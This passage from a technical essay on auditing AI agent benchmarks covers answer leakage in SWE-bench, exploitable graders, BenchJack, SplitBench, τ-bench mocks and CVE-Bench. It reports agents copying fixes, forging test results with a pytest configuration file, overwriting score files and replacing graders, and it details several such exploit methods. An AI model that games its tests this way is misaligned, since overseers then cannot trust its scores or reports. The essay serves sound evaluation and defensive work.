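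| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

Opus 4.8 scores almost 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 with the standard harness but only 6 points higher with the stricter one, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappears. Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 are level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.4 leads by nearly 4 points with the stricter one. The GPT models do not show the same increase in looking up answers from one version to the next as the Opus models, which counts against a general rule that newer models do it more.

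The audit found that 63% of Opus 4.8's passes involved a retrieved fix, but its score fell by only 14 points in the stricter rerun because it could solve many of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.8 originally passed 87.1% of the tasks, so it passed with a retrieved fix on about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1) and without one on about 32%. If it passed the same 32% and failed the same 13% in the rerun, the other 41 points of its new 73% score must come from the 55% where it had retrieved the fix. On that assumption, it solved about three quarters of those tasks again without the leak (41 ÷ 55).

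That assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, because an agent rarely passes the same set of tasks twice. If the model failed some tasks it had first passed without a retrieved fix, it must have solved more than three quarters of the leaked tasks again. If it solved some tasks it had first failed, the share is lower, but even if it solved all of them, it must still have solved leaked tasks worth 28 of the 55 points, or about half. So the model could probably have solved most of the tasks on which it copied the fix, provided the auditor's 63% is about right.

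The results for IQuest-Coder-V1 were similar. The model copied the answer in 24.4% of its runs, and its score fell by 5.2 points when its developers repeated the test. Assuming that every run with a copied answer originally passed and that nothing else changed, the model solved almost four fifths of those tasks again.

Throwing out every pass with a retrieved fix would thus give Opus 4.8 a score of 32%, which is much too low an estimate of its ability. The 73% is a better estimate, but the model may have solved some tasks again by remembering the fix from its training rather than working it out, and no change to the sandbox can prevent that. Compagna attributes 137 of Endor Labs' 182 confirmed cases to such recall, based on comments hundreds of characters long that matched the original fix exactly and official vulnerability numbers that appeared nowhere in the task.

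Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a coding tool, tested its own model alongside those of its competitors, and recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench, over public ones. Its model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in score on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor therefore doesn't treat the model's standard score as reliable. That makes it hard to dismiss the study as marketing. But the conclusion favours a benchmark that outsiders cannot inspect, so a laboratory without a product to sell should repeat the reruns.

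The share of lookups also depends heavily on the set-up. Jain reports that attempts became more frequent when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Shao and colleagues, who also used Opus 4.8 runs by default, examined 130 SWE-bench Pro runs chosen because they looked suspicious. They confirmed a misleading score or another fault that affected scoring in only 14, far below Cursor's rate, even though the selection should have raised the number. HackDetect requires evidence for every step from the exposed answer to the credit. In a check against human labels on a set of science tasks, it caught 29 of 38 runs that had copied from a source. Misses at that rate are too few to explain the difference, so the two groups' harnesses or prompts probably gave the agent different opportunities.

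### Whether a stricter rerun also removes legitimate help

The drop in a stricter rerun equals the effect of the leaks only if the new restrictions remove nothing else useful. Cursor's restrictions also removed the earlier commits, documentation and old discussions that a developer could consult, so some of the 14-point drop may come from tasks on which Opus 4.8 lost help it would have had in deployment.

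This part is probably small. Opus 4.6 faced the same restrictions and lost less than a point on either benchmark, so the tasks seldom require outside information. This isn't conclusive, because Opus 4.8 may be better at using documentation and earlier commits and so may lose more without them. The audit found that Opus 4.8 retrieved the actual fix in most of its successful runs, which supports the leak as the main cause.

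The rerun could also understate the effect of the leaks. Cursor's stricter harness still let agents reach package registries, where a newer release may contain the fix. Some agents may have installed such a release, as o3 did in CAISI's test. Jain calls the network control a best effort.

An evaluator can separate the two effects with a third set of runs, in which the harness removes only what would not exist in deployment: the later commits, the target project's current pages, its newer releases and any copies of the benchmark. The earlier history and general documentation stay available. The drop in score from the open runs to this set is the effect of the leaks. Any further drop in the fully closed harness comes from losing legitimate help and should not count as cheating.

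Search benchmarks need this separation even more, because finding information is the skill they test. When Han and colleagues turned search off, Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to about a third, whereas blocking Hugging Face lowered it only modestly. Treating the first drop as contamination would have misclassified nearly everything useful the agent did. They also limited the search to pages from before the benchmark's release. Scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so later pages had helped. But the filter relies on the dates that websites supply and lets through pages that have none.

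### Repairs

Each place where an answer can survive needs its own check, which the builder should run from inside the sandbox with the agent's permissions.

| Where the answer is | How to check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Later commits | Ask Git for the fix by its commit identifier, then search all stored commits for a distinctive line of the fix. | Keep only the starting commit and those that led to it. |
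| The project's pages on the web | Try to open the original pull request, both in a browser and through GitHub's programming interface. | Cut off the network, or allow only listed addresses. |
| Newer package versions | Try to install the latest release of the library under repair. | Offer a package registry frozen at the task's date. |
| Copies of the benchmark | Search the web for an exact sentence from the task. | Block the pages found, and read the logs for others. |
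| Leftover files | Search the disk for the fix, including installed copies of the project. | Rebuild the image with software from the task's date. |
| Configuration files | Look for the expected answer in every file the agent can read. | Store it where only the grader has access. |

Git keeps later commits for some time after the branches and tags that lead to them are deleted, so an agent can still retrieve them. Superconductor's thorough clean-up keeps the current branch and its history, removes every other branch, tag and link to a remote copy, clears Git's record of earlier positions, and then deletes all commits that nothing leads to any more. The agent can still see the earlier history, as in BeyondSWE, whereas Cursor's repository contains only a single commit.

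Epoch AI combines two of these repairs by removing all history after the date of the original issue and giving the agent no network access. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its systems, and one of the usual reasons is that their tests need a network connection. Builders can avoid part of this problem by installing everything a task needs before the run starts. If CAISI had done this, it would not have had to leave the internet on for installations.

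When a task requires the web, the builder must either allow only listed sites or block listed sites. A blocklist preserves more of the real setting, but it fails whenever a copy of the answers appears on an unlisted site, as Wang and colleagues' example from Chegg shows. One of Cursor's agents found a page that reproduced a SWE-bench task with its hidden tests and reference answer, and few builders would have thought to block that page in advance. Builders can improve the list by reading the logs after each round and adding the pages that agents have found. Scores from before and after an update are not strictly comparable, so published results should state which version of the list was used.

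Telling agents not to look for the answer helps less than removing it. Endor Labs forbade agents to recover an existing fix by any means, and Compagna believes the stricter wording led newer models to search the web and the Git history less. Opus 4.8 still read the repaired copy of Mako under those instructions. Without the folder containing that copy, the agent would have had to write the fix or recall it.

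## Checking whether the agent can influence its own grade

An agent that cannot find the answer may still pass by changing the tests or the report they produce. Code graders are vulnerable to this because reading a patch rarely shows whether it works. To check whether `HuberRegressor` still crashes, SWE-bench has to run the patched library, so the agent's code runs in the same environment as the tests. According to UT Austin's lecture slides *OS isolation*, grading "runs a stranger's program with your privileges".

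SWE-bench restores its own test files before running them but leaves any new files the patch adds. Pytest, the testing tool many of its projects use, automatically loads a configuration file from the repository's main folder, and code in that file can change how pytest records results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* describes a nine-line file that turns every outcome into a pass. An agent that submitted such a file on the scikit-learn task could get a log with ten passed tests without opening `huber.py`. The benchmark's maintainers note in the harness's code that a patch can print passing lines itself, but the harness catches this only if the test command also ends with an error, as Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Grades the Agent?*.

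In security engineering, a trust boundary separates what the evaluator controls from what an attacker may control. In SWE-bench, the verdict comes from the log, and the agent's code runs in the process that writes the log, so a boundary around the test files alone does not protect the score. A safe boundary has to contain everything that affects the score, including the programs that the tests call and the place where the result is stored.

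### What a false report is worth in deployment

If an agent forged the ten passes in the test report, a scikit-learn user with true/false data would still get the type error. Forging helps the agent in the sandbox because the run ends with the report and nobody uses the library afterwards.

Real projects share part of this weakness. Many automatically run their tests on each proposed change, and the same nine-line file could make those tests pass. But even if the project merged the patch, the bug would remain, and the file would stay in the repository, where another developer could find it. By the three questions from earlier, this exploit exists in deployment but has consequences there that the sandbox leaves out.

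Other forms of tampering have no counterpart in deployment. FrontierSWE, a set of long software projects, reads the score from a file in a folder the agent can write to. No company has a file that determines whether its software works, so this exploit is possible only in the sandbox. An agent that uses it has still given a reason to distrust it with a company's real records.

### Eight assumptions that fail

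*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, published in May 2026, sorts the flaws behind known incidents into eight classes. In each class, the benchmark's design depends on an assumption that an agent can make false.

| Flaw | Assumption that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent's changes do not reach the place where the tests run. | SWE-bench Verified runs the patch and the tests in one container. |
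| Answers shipped with the test | The agent cannot read the reference answers. | NetArena, a set of network-management tasks, publishes 5,000 questions with their answers. |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader handles an answer only as data. | One part of AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, runs certain answers as program code. |
| Prompt injection | A model that judges an answer ignores instructions inside it. | WebArena inserts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends. |
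| Weak string matching | An answer that contains the right words is right. | On WebArena, one long list of numbers matches many short answers. |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | A run without a recorded failure has succeeded. | MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, leaves the score blank when its scoring function crashes, and later steps do not count a blank as a failure. |
| Trust in untrusted output | Only the grader could have written the result. | FrontierSWE reads a score file that the agent can write in advance. |
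| Excessive permissions | Access that the task does not need does no harm. | An AgentBench container runs with administrator rights and can control other containers on the same machine. |

The classes overlap, and an exploit often combines several flaws. For example, excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they let an agent that exploits a small flaw elsewhere take control of the whole machine.

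BenchJack, the auditing tool that accompanies this list, takes a coding agent through three stages. In reconnaissance, the agent maps how the benchmark runs, where its scoring code is and where the tested agent's output enters that code. In the flaw scan, it checks for each of the eight classes and records every flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. In exploit construction, it writes and refines a working exploit that aims for the highest score without solving any tasks. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

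BenchJack audited ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are so varied that the exploit worked only on the database part. The number of flaws is a poor guide to severity, because most affected either one task or every task. Isolation failures were fairly rare, but a single one usually made the whole benchmark exploitable.

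The team then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original exploits almost stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked the repaired versions. This first repair more than halved the share of exploitable tasks on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop programs. On these four, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though a stronger auditor might still find exploits there. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first repair. The team attributes this to the agent and the grader sharing an environment, which no patch to the scoring code can change.

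BenchJack comes with a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. According to the checklist, builders should copy the agent's work out of its environment before inspecting it, keep crashed runs in the total, and submit an empty reply to every task, since some graders accept one. Its most useful advice is that whoever reviews the scoring code should ask of each input the code reads, "what if the agent controlled this?"

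### Possible exploits and the ones agents use

BenchJack's near-perfect scores show what an attacker can do after reading the benchmark's code, but they don't measure how much of a published score comes from exploits, because a model that is just trying to do the task may never look for one.

The share of tasks found to be exploitable depends on the attacker. BenchJack could exploit almost all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which three models also tried to cheat, but without seeing the grading code, and found exploits in 47 of the 89 (53%). Across five benchmarks with 1,860 tasks, the share was 22%. Terminal-Bench 2.0's 53% is still high for a benchmark whose builders, according to the LessWrong essay *Every benchmark is broken*, spent an average of three hours reviewing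 each task and had an adversarial agent look for exploits.

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* says that the loophole agents use most often is finding solutions on the internet, so tampering doesn't seem to be the usual exploit in ordinary runs on this benchmark. But agents sometimes tamper without any instruction to cheat. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* cites METR's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Houlamy and colleagues describe two of METR's cases. One model retrieved an answer that the scorer had already computed in the same process, and another replaced the grader with one that accepted every submission.

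As with leaked answers, an auditor has to check whether the agent used the chance to influence its grade. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a telecom task on which two agents got full marks, although one worked out which records belonged to the same customer and the other copied the groups from an answer file online.

BenchShield, a monitoring system from Zheng and colleagues, first searches a task for ways an agent could influence its score. During the run it records what the agent changed, which files reached the grader and where the score came from. In a test on 144 honest and dishonest runs, BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 and was right in 96% of those cases. A language model given only the task, the agent's log and the result was right in 36%. But among 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks, BenchShield wrongly flagged three as dishonest and reached no verdict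 on ten. A person should therefore check a flagged run before discarding its score. The full analysis costs about $5 to $10 per run, so a laboratory with thousands of runs might reserve it for suspicious ones.

Zheng and colleagues also labelled 456 runs by hand and found exploits in 69%. They selected these runs from a much larger collection and included some in which somebody had told the agent to cheat, so the figure does not estimate how common exploits are. Half of the first attempts at an exploit came after 60% of the run had passed, usually following legitimate work, so an auditor who reads only the start of a log will miss many of them.

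### Cheaper protections and their limits

The easiest protection is to restore the test files before grading, as SWE-bench does. This undoes direct edits to the tests, but tests also depend on other programs. In one attack on Terminal-Bench, the agent replaces a download program. When the test set-up later calls that program, the replacement installs a modified test runner that always reports success, even though every test file is intact. SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance jobs, is exposed in the same way because it grades on the machine that the agent has just used. The agent's edits to the tests remain there unless the harness restores the files, and restoring them doesn't undo changes to other programs.

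A harness can also run the agent and the grader under separate user accounts, so that the operating system stops the agent from reading or changing the grader's files. METR's Task Standard, a format for evaluation tasks, does this inside a single container. Zheng and colleagues traced the known exploits in 178 task packages to see how much each kind of isolation achieves alone. An unprivileged account blocked the exploit in roughly half of the packages where agents had read protected information, and in roughly half of those where they had changed something belonging to the grader. Making the task files read-only blocked a third of the cases where agents had changed grader files, but it didn't stop agents from altering the programs and libraries around those files.

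Restricting privileges also takes little work. According to METR's *Hardening high risk evals*, most tasks run unchanged in a strict mode that prevents programs from gaining privileges they did not start with.

Blocking the network closed only 2% of the routes in this collection, but the collection consists mostly of exploits inside the container. The low figure is therefore not a reason to leave the network open, and Terminal-Bench's maintainers name online solutions as the most common loophole.

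#### A separate container for grading

Grading in a separate container is much more effective. In Zheng and colleagues' analysis, it removed the exposure in 82 to 95% of the affected packages in each of four categories: reading protected information, changing the grader's files, passing undeclared files to the grader and supplying the score directly. Harbor (2026), the framework used to define tasks in both Terminal-Bench and the coding benchmark DeepSWE, added this option in May. A task's author lists the files that the grader needs, and Harbor copies only those into a second sandbox. The author can also install the grader's software there in advance, which avoids failed installations during grading. But the grader receives only files, so it can't check a server that the agent left running.

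Terminal-Bench 2.0 grades in the agent's own container. DeepSWE grades in a separate container but applies the agent's patch there before running the tests, so any file the patch adds is present during grading. That would include the nine-line pytest file.

Zheng and colleagues found an example of this in a task that asks for a proof in Lean, a programming language used to check mathematical proofs. The agent's submission switched off Lean's proof checking and then gave an invalid proof. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch in its own container and awarded full marks. A mathematician who rebuilt the project from the same files could also be fooled, at least until someone noticed the setting. The separate container protected the grader's own files, but the agent had disabled the check through a file it was allowed to submit.

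#### Repeated attack and repair

Zeng and colleagues tried to close such gaps by repeatedly attacking and repairing the grader. They first moved grading to a separate container. GPT-5.6 Luna, a comparatively weak model, then attacked the grader with full access to its code and fixed the flaws it had exploited, for up to 15 rounds. Each repair had to pass a review, and the repaired grader had to accept the known honest solutions. A fresh agent also had to be able to solve the task. They then had stronger models attack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table gives the share of attempts in which Claude Opus 5 passed without doing the task.

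| What the attacker knows | Original | Separate container | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| The task and published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The task and the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The separate container greatly reduced attacks by a model that couldn't see the grader, but it made almost no difference to an informed one. Published exploits even made attackers less successful, probably because they relied on routes that the new container had closed. After hardening, an informed attacker still succeeded in 63% of attempts. That figure is a worst case, because these attackers were told to cheat. But graders of public benchmarks are often public too, so a model may have seen the code in training or find it online.

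A task from the astronomy library Astropy shows why one repair is rarely enough. The separate container still received the agent's whole project folder, so the agent's own tests could replace the real ones. Luna limited the copying to the one file that the task was about. The next attack disabled a comparison function that the tests imported from another library. Luna wrote a new comparison function, the next attack overwrote it, and Luna then moved the comparisons into the tests. More attacks and repairs followed. Opus 5, given the grader's code, failed in all three attempts against the final version but succeeded in all three against a version that Luna had repaired only once, after collecting a batch of attacks.

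Hardening a grader can also make it reject honest work. On one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 known solutions but would have failed a new, equally valid one because it no longer copied a file that solution needed. The fresh agent exposed the problem in time. The share of honest attempts that passed fell from 93% to 91% with the checks on repairs, and would have fallen to 71% without any of them. A builder who hardens a grader therefore has to report the honest pass rate as well as the exploit rate, since a grader that rejected everything would also block every exploit.

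### SplitBench

All of these measures still compute the verdict where the agent's code runs. SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues published in November 2026, computes it elsewhere. Its running example is a DeepSWE task about ABS, a small scripting language. The agent must extend the interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter, "ace". In the original benchmark, the expression, the expected value and the comparison are all in one test file, which runs together with the agent's code.

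SplitBench grades the same task in these steps:

1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own environment and may try out any expressions it likes.
2. When it stops, SplitBench lists the files that the agent changed in the interpreter's repository. It ignores test files, and anything the agent did elsewhere on the machine stays behind.
3. SplitBench copies the changed files into a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter.
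4. A small program, the adapter, receives the test expressions without the expected values. It runs the interpreter on each of them and returns whatever comes out.
5. SplitBench checks that the reply has the agreed format and size.
6. A separate component, the Oracle, compares the returned values with the correct ones. Only the Oracle has these, and it runs outside the environment that contains the agent's code.

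SplitBench treats the environment with the adapter as if the agent had already taken it over. A message that all tests have passed would not help the agent, because the Oracle checks only for values such as "ace". The agent's code would have to return the right value for expressions it first receives during grading, which amounts to solving the task if the tests are good. A crash or a malformed reply counts as a failure.

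Each group of tests also gets a new environment. A Terminal-Bench task shows why. It asks for a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program, and the original grader runs the two versions one after the other in the same environment. The Python version can therefore replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer.

#### Converting existing tasks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, and succeeded with 180. Of the other 22, 14 need something that SplitBench by design cannot grade, such as a running service, special privileges or a speed target. One AI agent wrote each conversion and another reviewed it, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The reviewer found something to correct in 173 of the 180, including security problems in 67.

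To see whether the converted tasks still measured the same thing, the team had two models attempt them and graded the same files with both graders. The graders gave the same result in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader was wrong because it counted crashed tests as passed. In most of the others, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. A builder can therefore make a benchmark much more resistant to exploits without making it noticeably harder or easier for honest agents.

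During conversion, agents also wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none, but this is weak evidence that SplitBench resists attacks, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected the attacks written for it. They later ran a better test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 attacked every converted task with access to the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench blocked 126 of the 168 attempts that ran to completion (75%).

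Of the 42 attacks that passed, 33 succeeded because the task's tests were weak. One task asks for the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) in a dataset, but its test checks only whether the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. The attacker passed by submitting a file with every number below ten million, which anyone who needed the count would have rejected immediately. Five more attacks used only published answers, and one exploited a mistake in the conversion, where a comment in the Oracle's code revealed a chess move.

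In the remaining three, the agent's code took over the adapter and produced the expected values without implementing the required feature. One task was to make a web library reject certain malicious inputs. The agent left the library unchanged and replaced the adapter's function with one that reported a rejection whenever such an input arrived. This exploit works only in the sandbox, because a deployed library has no adapter and the unrepaired code would still accept the inputs.

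None of the attacks passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself, but the experiment did not cover every kind of attack. The attacker had instructions not to break out of its container or attack the network controls, and the model's safety filters stopped another 12 attempts at this level of knowledge. Most of the DeepSWE tasks also come with many older tests, sometimes thousands, which check that existing features still work. For 87 of the 112 converted tasks, SplitBench's design makes an exception for these older tests and accepts the test runner's own report on them, so an agent could add the requested feature, break something else and forge that part of the report, as it could in the original benchmark.

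#### Harbor's Rewardkit Worker

Harbor has since added a similar but lighter option. The Rewardkit Worker, which its developers proposed in October 2026, lets a grader run the submitted code under a restricted account inside the grading container, so that the code doesn't report its own result. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it. Houlamy and colleagues, who are promoting a rival system, list its weaknesses. The expected answers stay in the same container as the agent's code, protected only by file permissions, and a task's test cases share that container. Each task author also decides whether to use the Worker and what to accept from the submitted code. The Worker won't help if a grader treats a program's own signal that it finished without errors as proof of success.

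For a builder who already uses Harbor's separate container, the Worker is probably the easier next step, and SplitBench is safer if the score matters enough to justify converting the tasks. Neither helps much when the result of a task is a running system instead of a set of files. Many browser and desktop tasks are like this, so their graders have to inspect a system that the agent has just been using.

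## Checking simulated tools, copied websites and simulated users

An agent that cancels a booking or issues a refund changes a record in a company's systems. To avoid testing agents on a real airline's records, the sandbox contains a mock, which takes the same requests as the real service and returns similar replies. Protecting the grader doesn't prevent exploits if the mock accepts a request that the airline would refuse, or if helping the customer properly leaves the same records as doing nothing.

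### How a mocked service works

The simplest mock returns a fixed reply to each kind of request, such as "refund issued" for any booking number. Better mocks are short programs that read and update a small database, as in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier. A call to cancel a reservation changes its status, so a later lookup shows it as cancelled.

Writing such a program for every service takes a lot of work, so some builders have a language model write the replies instead. The model takes the agent's request and a description of the tool, and generates a plausible response. This method can cover many more services, but without a database the model has to invent the records. It may confirm a refund for a booking that doesn't exist, or contradict itself a few steps later. An auditor can test for this by requesting a made-up booking and by checking whether a change persists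 after several other calls. The grader shouldn't accept the model's confirmation as proof of success, because a real service might have rejected the same request.

A database makes grading simpler. In Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, the version of τ²-bench in the UK AI Security Institute's collection of evaluations, the grader for banking tasks usually carries out the required actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. Agents that reach the same end state by different routes get the same grade.

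### What a mock lets through

τ-bench gives the agent the airline's rules in a document, but its functions don't necessarily enforce them. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found a reference answer that broke the rules itself. The policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. The stored solution looks up the customer and immediately sends a certificate for $150, so the function evidently accepts the call without checking the condition.

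Whether this is a sandbox-only exploit depends on the airline. Some booking software would block the certificate until the agent had changed the reservation. Other airlines let staff issue certificates and rely on written rules, so an agent that ignored the rules would give away real money. The mock should enforce exactly the rules that the real software enforces.

A small database also makes people and records easier to find. τ-bench's shop has only 500 users, so a first name narrows the search to a handful of customers, whereas finding someone in a large retailer's database would take more details. Its airline uses identifiers such as `emma_kim_9957`. An agent that knew the customer's name could find the four digits in at most 10,000 attempts, if nothing limited the number of tries. Builders can easily prevent this by using longer random identifiers and giving several customers the same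 name.

Some graders also miss damage. τ-bench compares the whole database, so an agent that returned the right item but also cancelled a stranger's order would fail. A grader that checks only for the expected change would miss the cancelled order, and so would one that checks only whether the agent took the required actions, which is how Inspect Evals grades some banking tasks.

In the original code for the banking tasks, the database has no table for one type of report, so the mock stores nothing when an agent files one. Inspect Evals added the table and states that this doesn't affect scoring, because the same code builds both the expected and the actual database. That is true for an agent that files the report. But in the original version, an agent that skipped the report would leave an identical database, so the omission would go undetected unless the task also checked for the call.

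### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on faults like these. Its main parts cover task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent solved the task. The rest covers what builders disclose about their benchmark's weaknesses.

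The team applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had shortcuts or impossible tasks, seven had faulty outcome checks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or its layout in memory. WebArena's answer checks overstated scores by at most 5.2 points. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post by ddkang, describes an agent that reported a route's duration as "45 + 8 minutes", which WebArena accepted although the right answer was 63 minutes.

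The best-known finding is that an agent that sends only empty replies passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In these tasks, the customer asks for something that the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent based on GPT-4o scored only 35% on the airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, part of a public leaderboard, lists GPT-4.1 at 16% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%.

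A model can legitimately earn the 38 points that a do-nothing agent gets by reading the policy and correctly refusing. But the grader also passes a model that got confused and gave up. Evaluators can make the score more informative by reporting results for the 31 airline tasks that require a change separately from the 19 that don't. The do-nothing agent would score 0% on the first group and 100% on the second.

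Zhu and colleagues also found that in 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the grader searches the agent's messages for an exact piece of text from the database. An agent can pass these tasks by sending the customer the entire database, which would be a serious data breach at a real company.

### A refund that the policy forbids

EvalScope's *τ²-bench* gives one of the impossible airline tasks in full. A customer named Emma Kim wants to cancel reservation EHGLP3, but only with a refund. She booked more than 24 hours ago and explains the delay by saying she was out of town. If the agent refuses, she adds that somebody told her she didn't need insurance. The policy doesn't allow the cancellation, so the list of required actions is empty.

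A good agent looks up the reservation, sees that the policy rules out a refund, and explains this to Kim, leaving the reservation unchanged. An agent that says nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes the database comparison too. So does an agent that tells Kim her refund is on its way but never issues it, which is worse service than silence. In deployment, Kim would contact the airline again after either the silence or the false promise.

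A builder can repair the task in two ways. One is to check the agent's reply. The version of the task that EvalScope shows includes the statement that the agent should refuse to proceed with the cancellation, and a second language model can judge whether the conversation fits that statement. The other is to add a matching task in which Kim makes the same request for a reservation she booked that morning, so the policy allows the refund, and to give the agent credit only if it handles both requests correctly.

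| What the agent does | Database comparison only | Database and reply | Database comparison on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the booking and follows the policy | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sends empty replies | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Promises every refund but issues none | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Refuses every request without checking | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Issues every refund | Fail | Fail | Fail |

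An agent that always refuses would pass a check of the reply alone but fail the matching task. However, an agent that issues the refund that is due and falsely promises the one that isn't would pass both database comparisons. The safest design therefore uses both the matching task and the reply check. An agent that decided at random whether to refuse or refund would still pass both tasks a quarter of the time, so a benchmark needs more than one such pair.

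The model that judges replies needs testing too. A builder can give it an honest refusal, an empty conversation and a false promise, and check that it accepts only the refusal.

### Which faults builders have repaired

τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added written goals like the one in Kim's task. Whether silence still passes depends on whether the harness counts them. Inspect Evals does so for the airline tasks, where a grading model has to find that the agent met every goal. Its description of retail scoring mentions only tool calls and information given to the customer, so an empty conversation may still pass the few retail tasks that require no action.

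A later version, τ³-bench, was released in March 2026 with more than 75 task fixes, according to EvalScope's *tau3 bench*. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says in *𝜏³-Bench* that these fixes correct wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading criteria. The announcement doesn't specifically mention the do-nothing pass. Anyone who relies on a τ-bench score can check for it at almost no cost by running the same version with an agent that sends only empty replies.

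Correcting a reference answer can add to the problem. In the task with the $150 certificate, the customer doesn't want to change or cancel the flight, so the agent should not send a certificate. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer to reflect this in their revised benchmark, τ-bench Verified. The correct outcome is now an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing also passes this task if the check only compares databases.

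Many of the other faults in τ-bench made it too hard. Princeton HAL counts 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as faulty and offers the remaining 26 as a separate set. The faults include wrong passenger details in the stored answer, answers that contradict the policy, and dates in the past that make the requested booking impossible. The top nine agents on Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* score between 45% and 83%, while the top nine on the corresponding page for the original tasks score between 32% and 59%. The two groups may not contain the same agents, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the faulty tasks lowered scores.

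Another simplification is that mocked tools seldom break. On the same pages, Princeton HAL reports deliberately introducing faults and measuring how well agents kept their accuracy. The top eight agents on the clean tasks scored between 0.97 and 1.00 out of 1 on this measure, so reliable tools don't seem to explain much of their success. But the site ranks these agents as the most robust, and weaker ones may depend more on tools that always work.

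Some builders now apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve published machine-learning results, keeps the test data away from the agent and has a separate agent compute the score with standard code. The builders also closed shortcuts that a pilot study had exposed in the original code repositories. They say the main item they don't satisfy is a comparison with human researchers. A self-assessment is weaker evidence than an outside audit, but it gives an auditor a list of claims to check.

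### Simulated attack targets

CVE-Bench runs copies of real web applications, but it simplifies the proof that an attack worked. Its grader checks only for an effect on the server. As described earlier, this let GPT-4o bypass the vulnerability by flooding a server with random data. The task called for a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop.

CAISI found successful bypasses by five models on its set of 15 tasks. Several models exploited the same few tasks, which suggests loopholes in those tasks rather than a habit of one model. CAISI also found that seven models edited their local copy of the server's source code, which they had been given to study, to make it easier to attack. These edits never affected the test because the real target ran on another machine.

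In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe repairing other loopholes in the public benchmark. In one type of task, the agent has to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server, but the old grader checked only whether anything had contacted it. The team became suspicious when a GPT-4o agent kept passing a difficult task of this type, and they found that the agent had contacted the server directly over the network that the containers shared. A real attacker would gain nothing by doing that, since the aim is to misuse the application's own access. The new version accepts connections only from the application, and success rates fell by up to 10%.

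Another type of task involves time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query and infers the stored data from how long the database takes to reply. The old grader checked for the command `SLEEP` in the database's log, so agents could pass by putting the command in a part of the query that never ran. The new version requires them to retrieve data from a particular column, as a real attacker would want to do. This change affected up to nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%, though the typical effect was probably smaller.

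Two more tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and one had left the administrator's page open to anyone. The new version corrects all three. The team lists no change that would stop an agent from flooding a server, so evaluators who accept an unresponsive server as proof should also check which requests the agent sent.

### Copied and live websites

A self-hosted copy of a website usually lacks many of the obstacles agents face on live sites, such as logins, pop-ups, bot checks, and content that changes between visits. Most of these omissions make a task easier without creating an exploit. An agent that never has to close a cookie banner hasn't cheated, though its score may overstate how well it would do on live sites. The exploits found in copied sites come mainly from the grading, as in WebArena, where the agent can read the answers.

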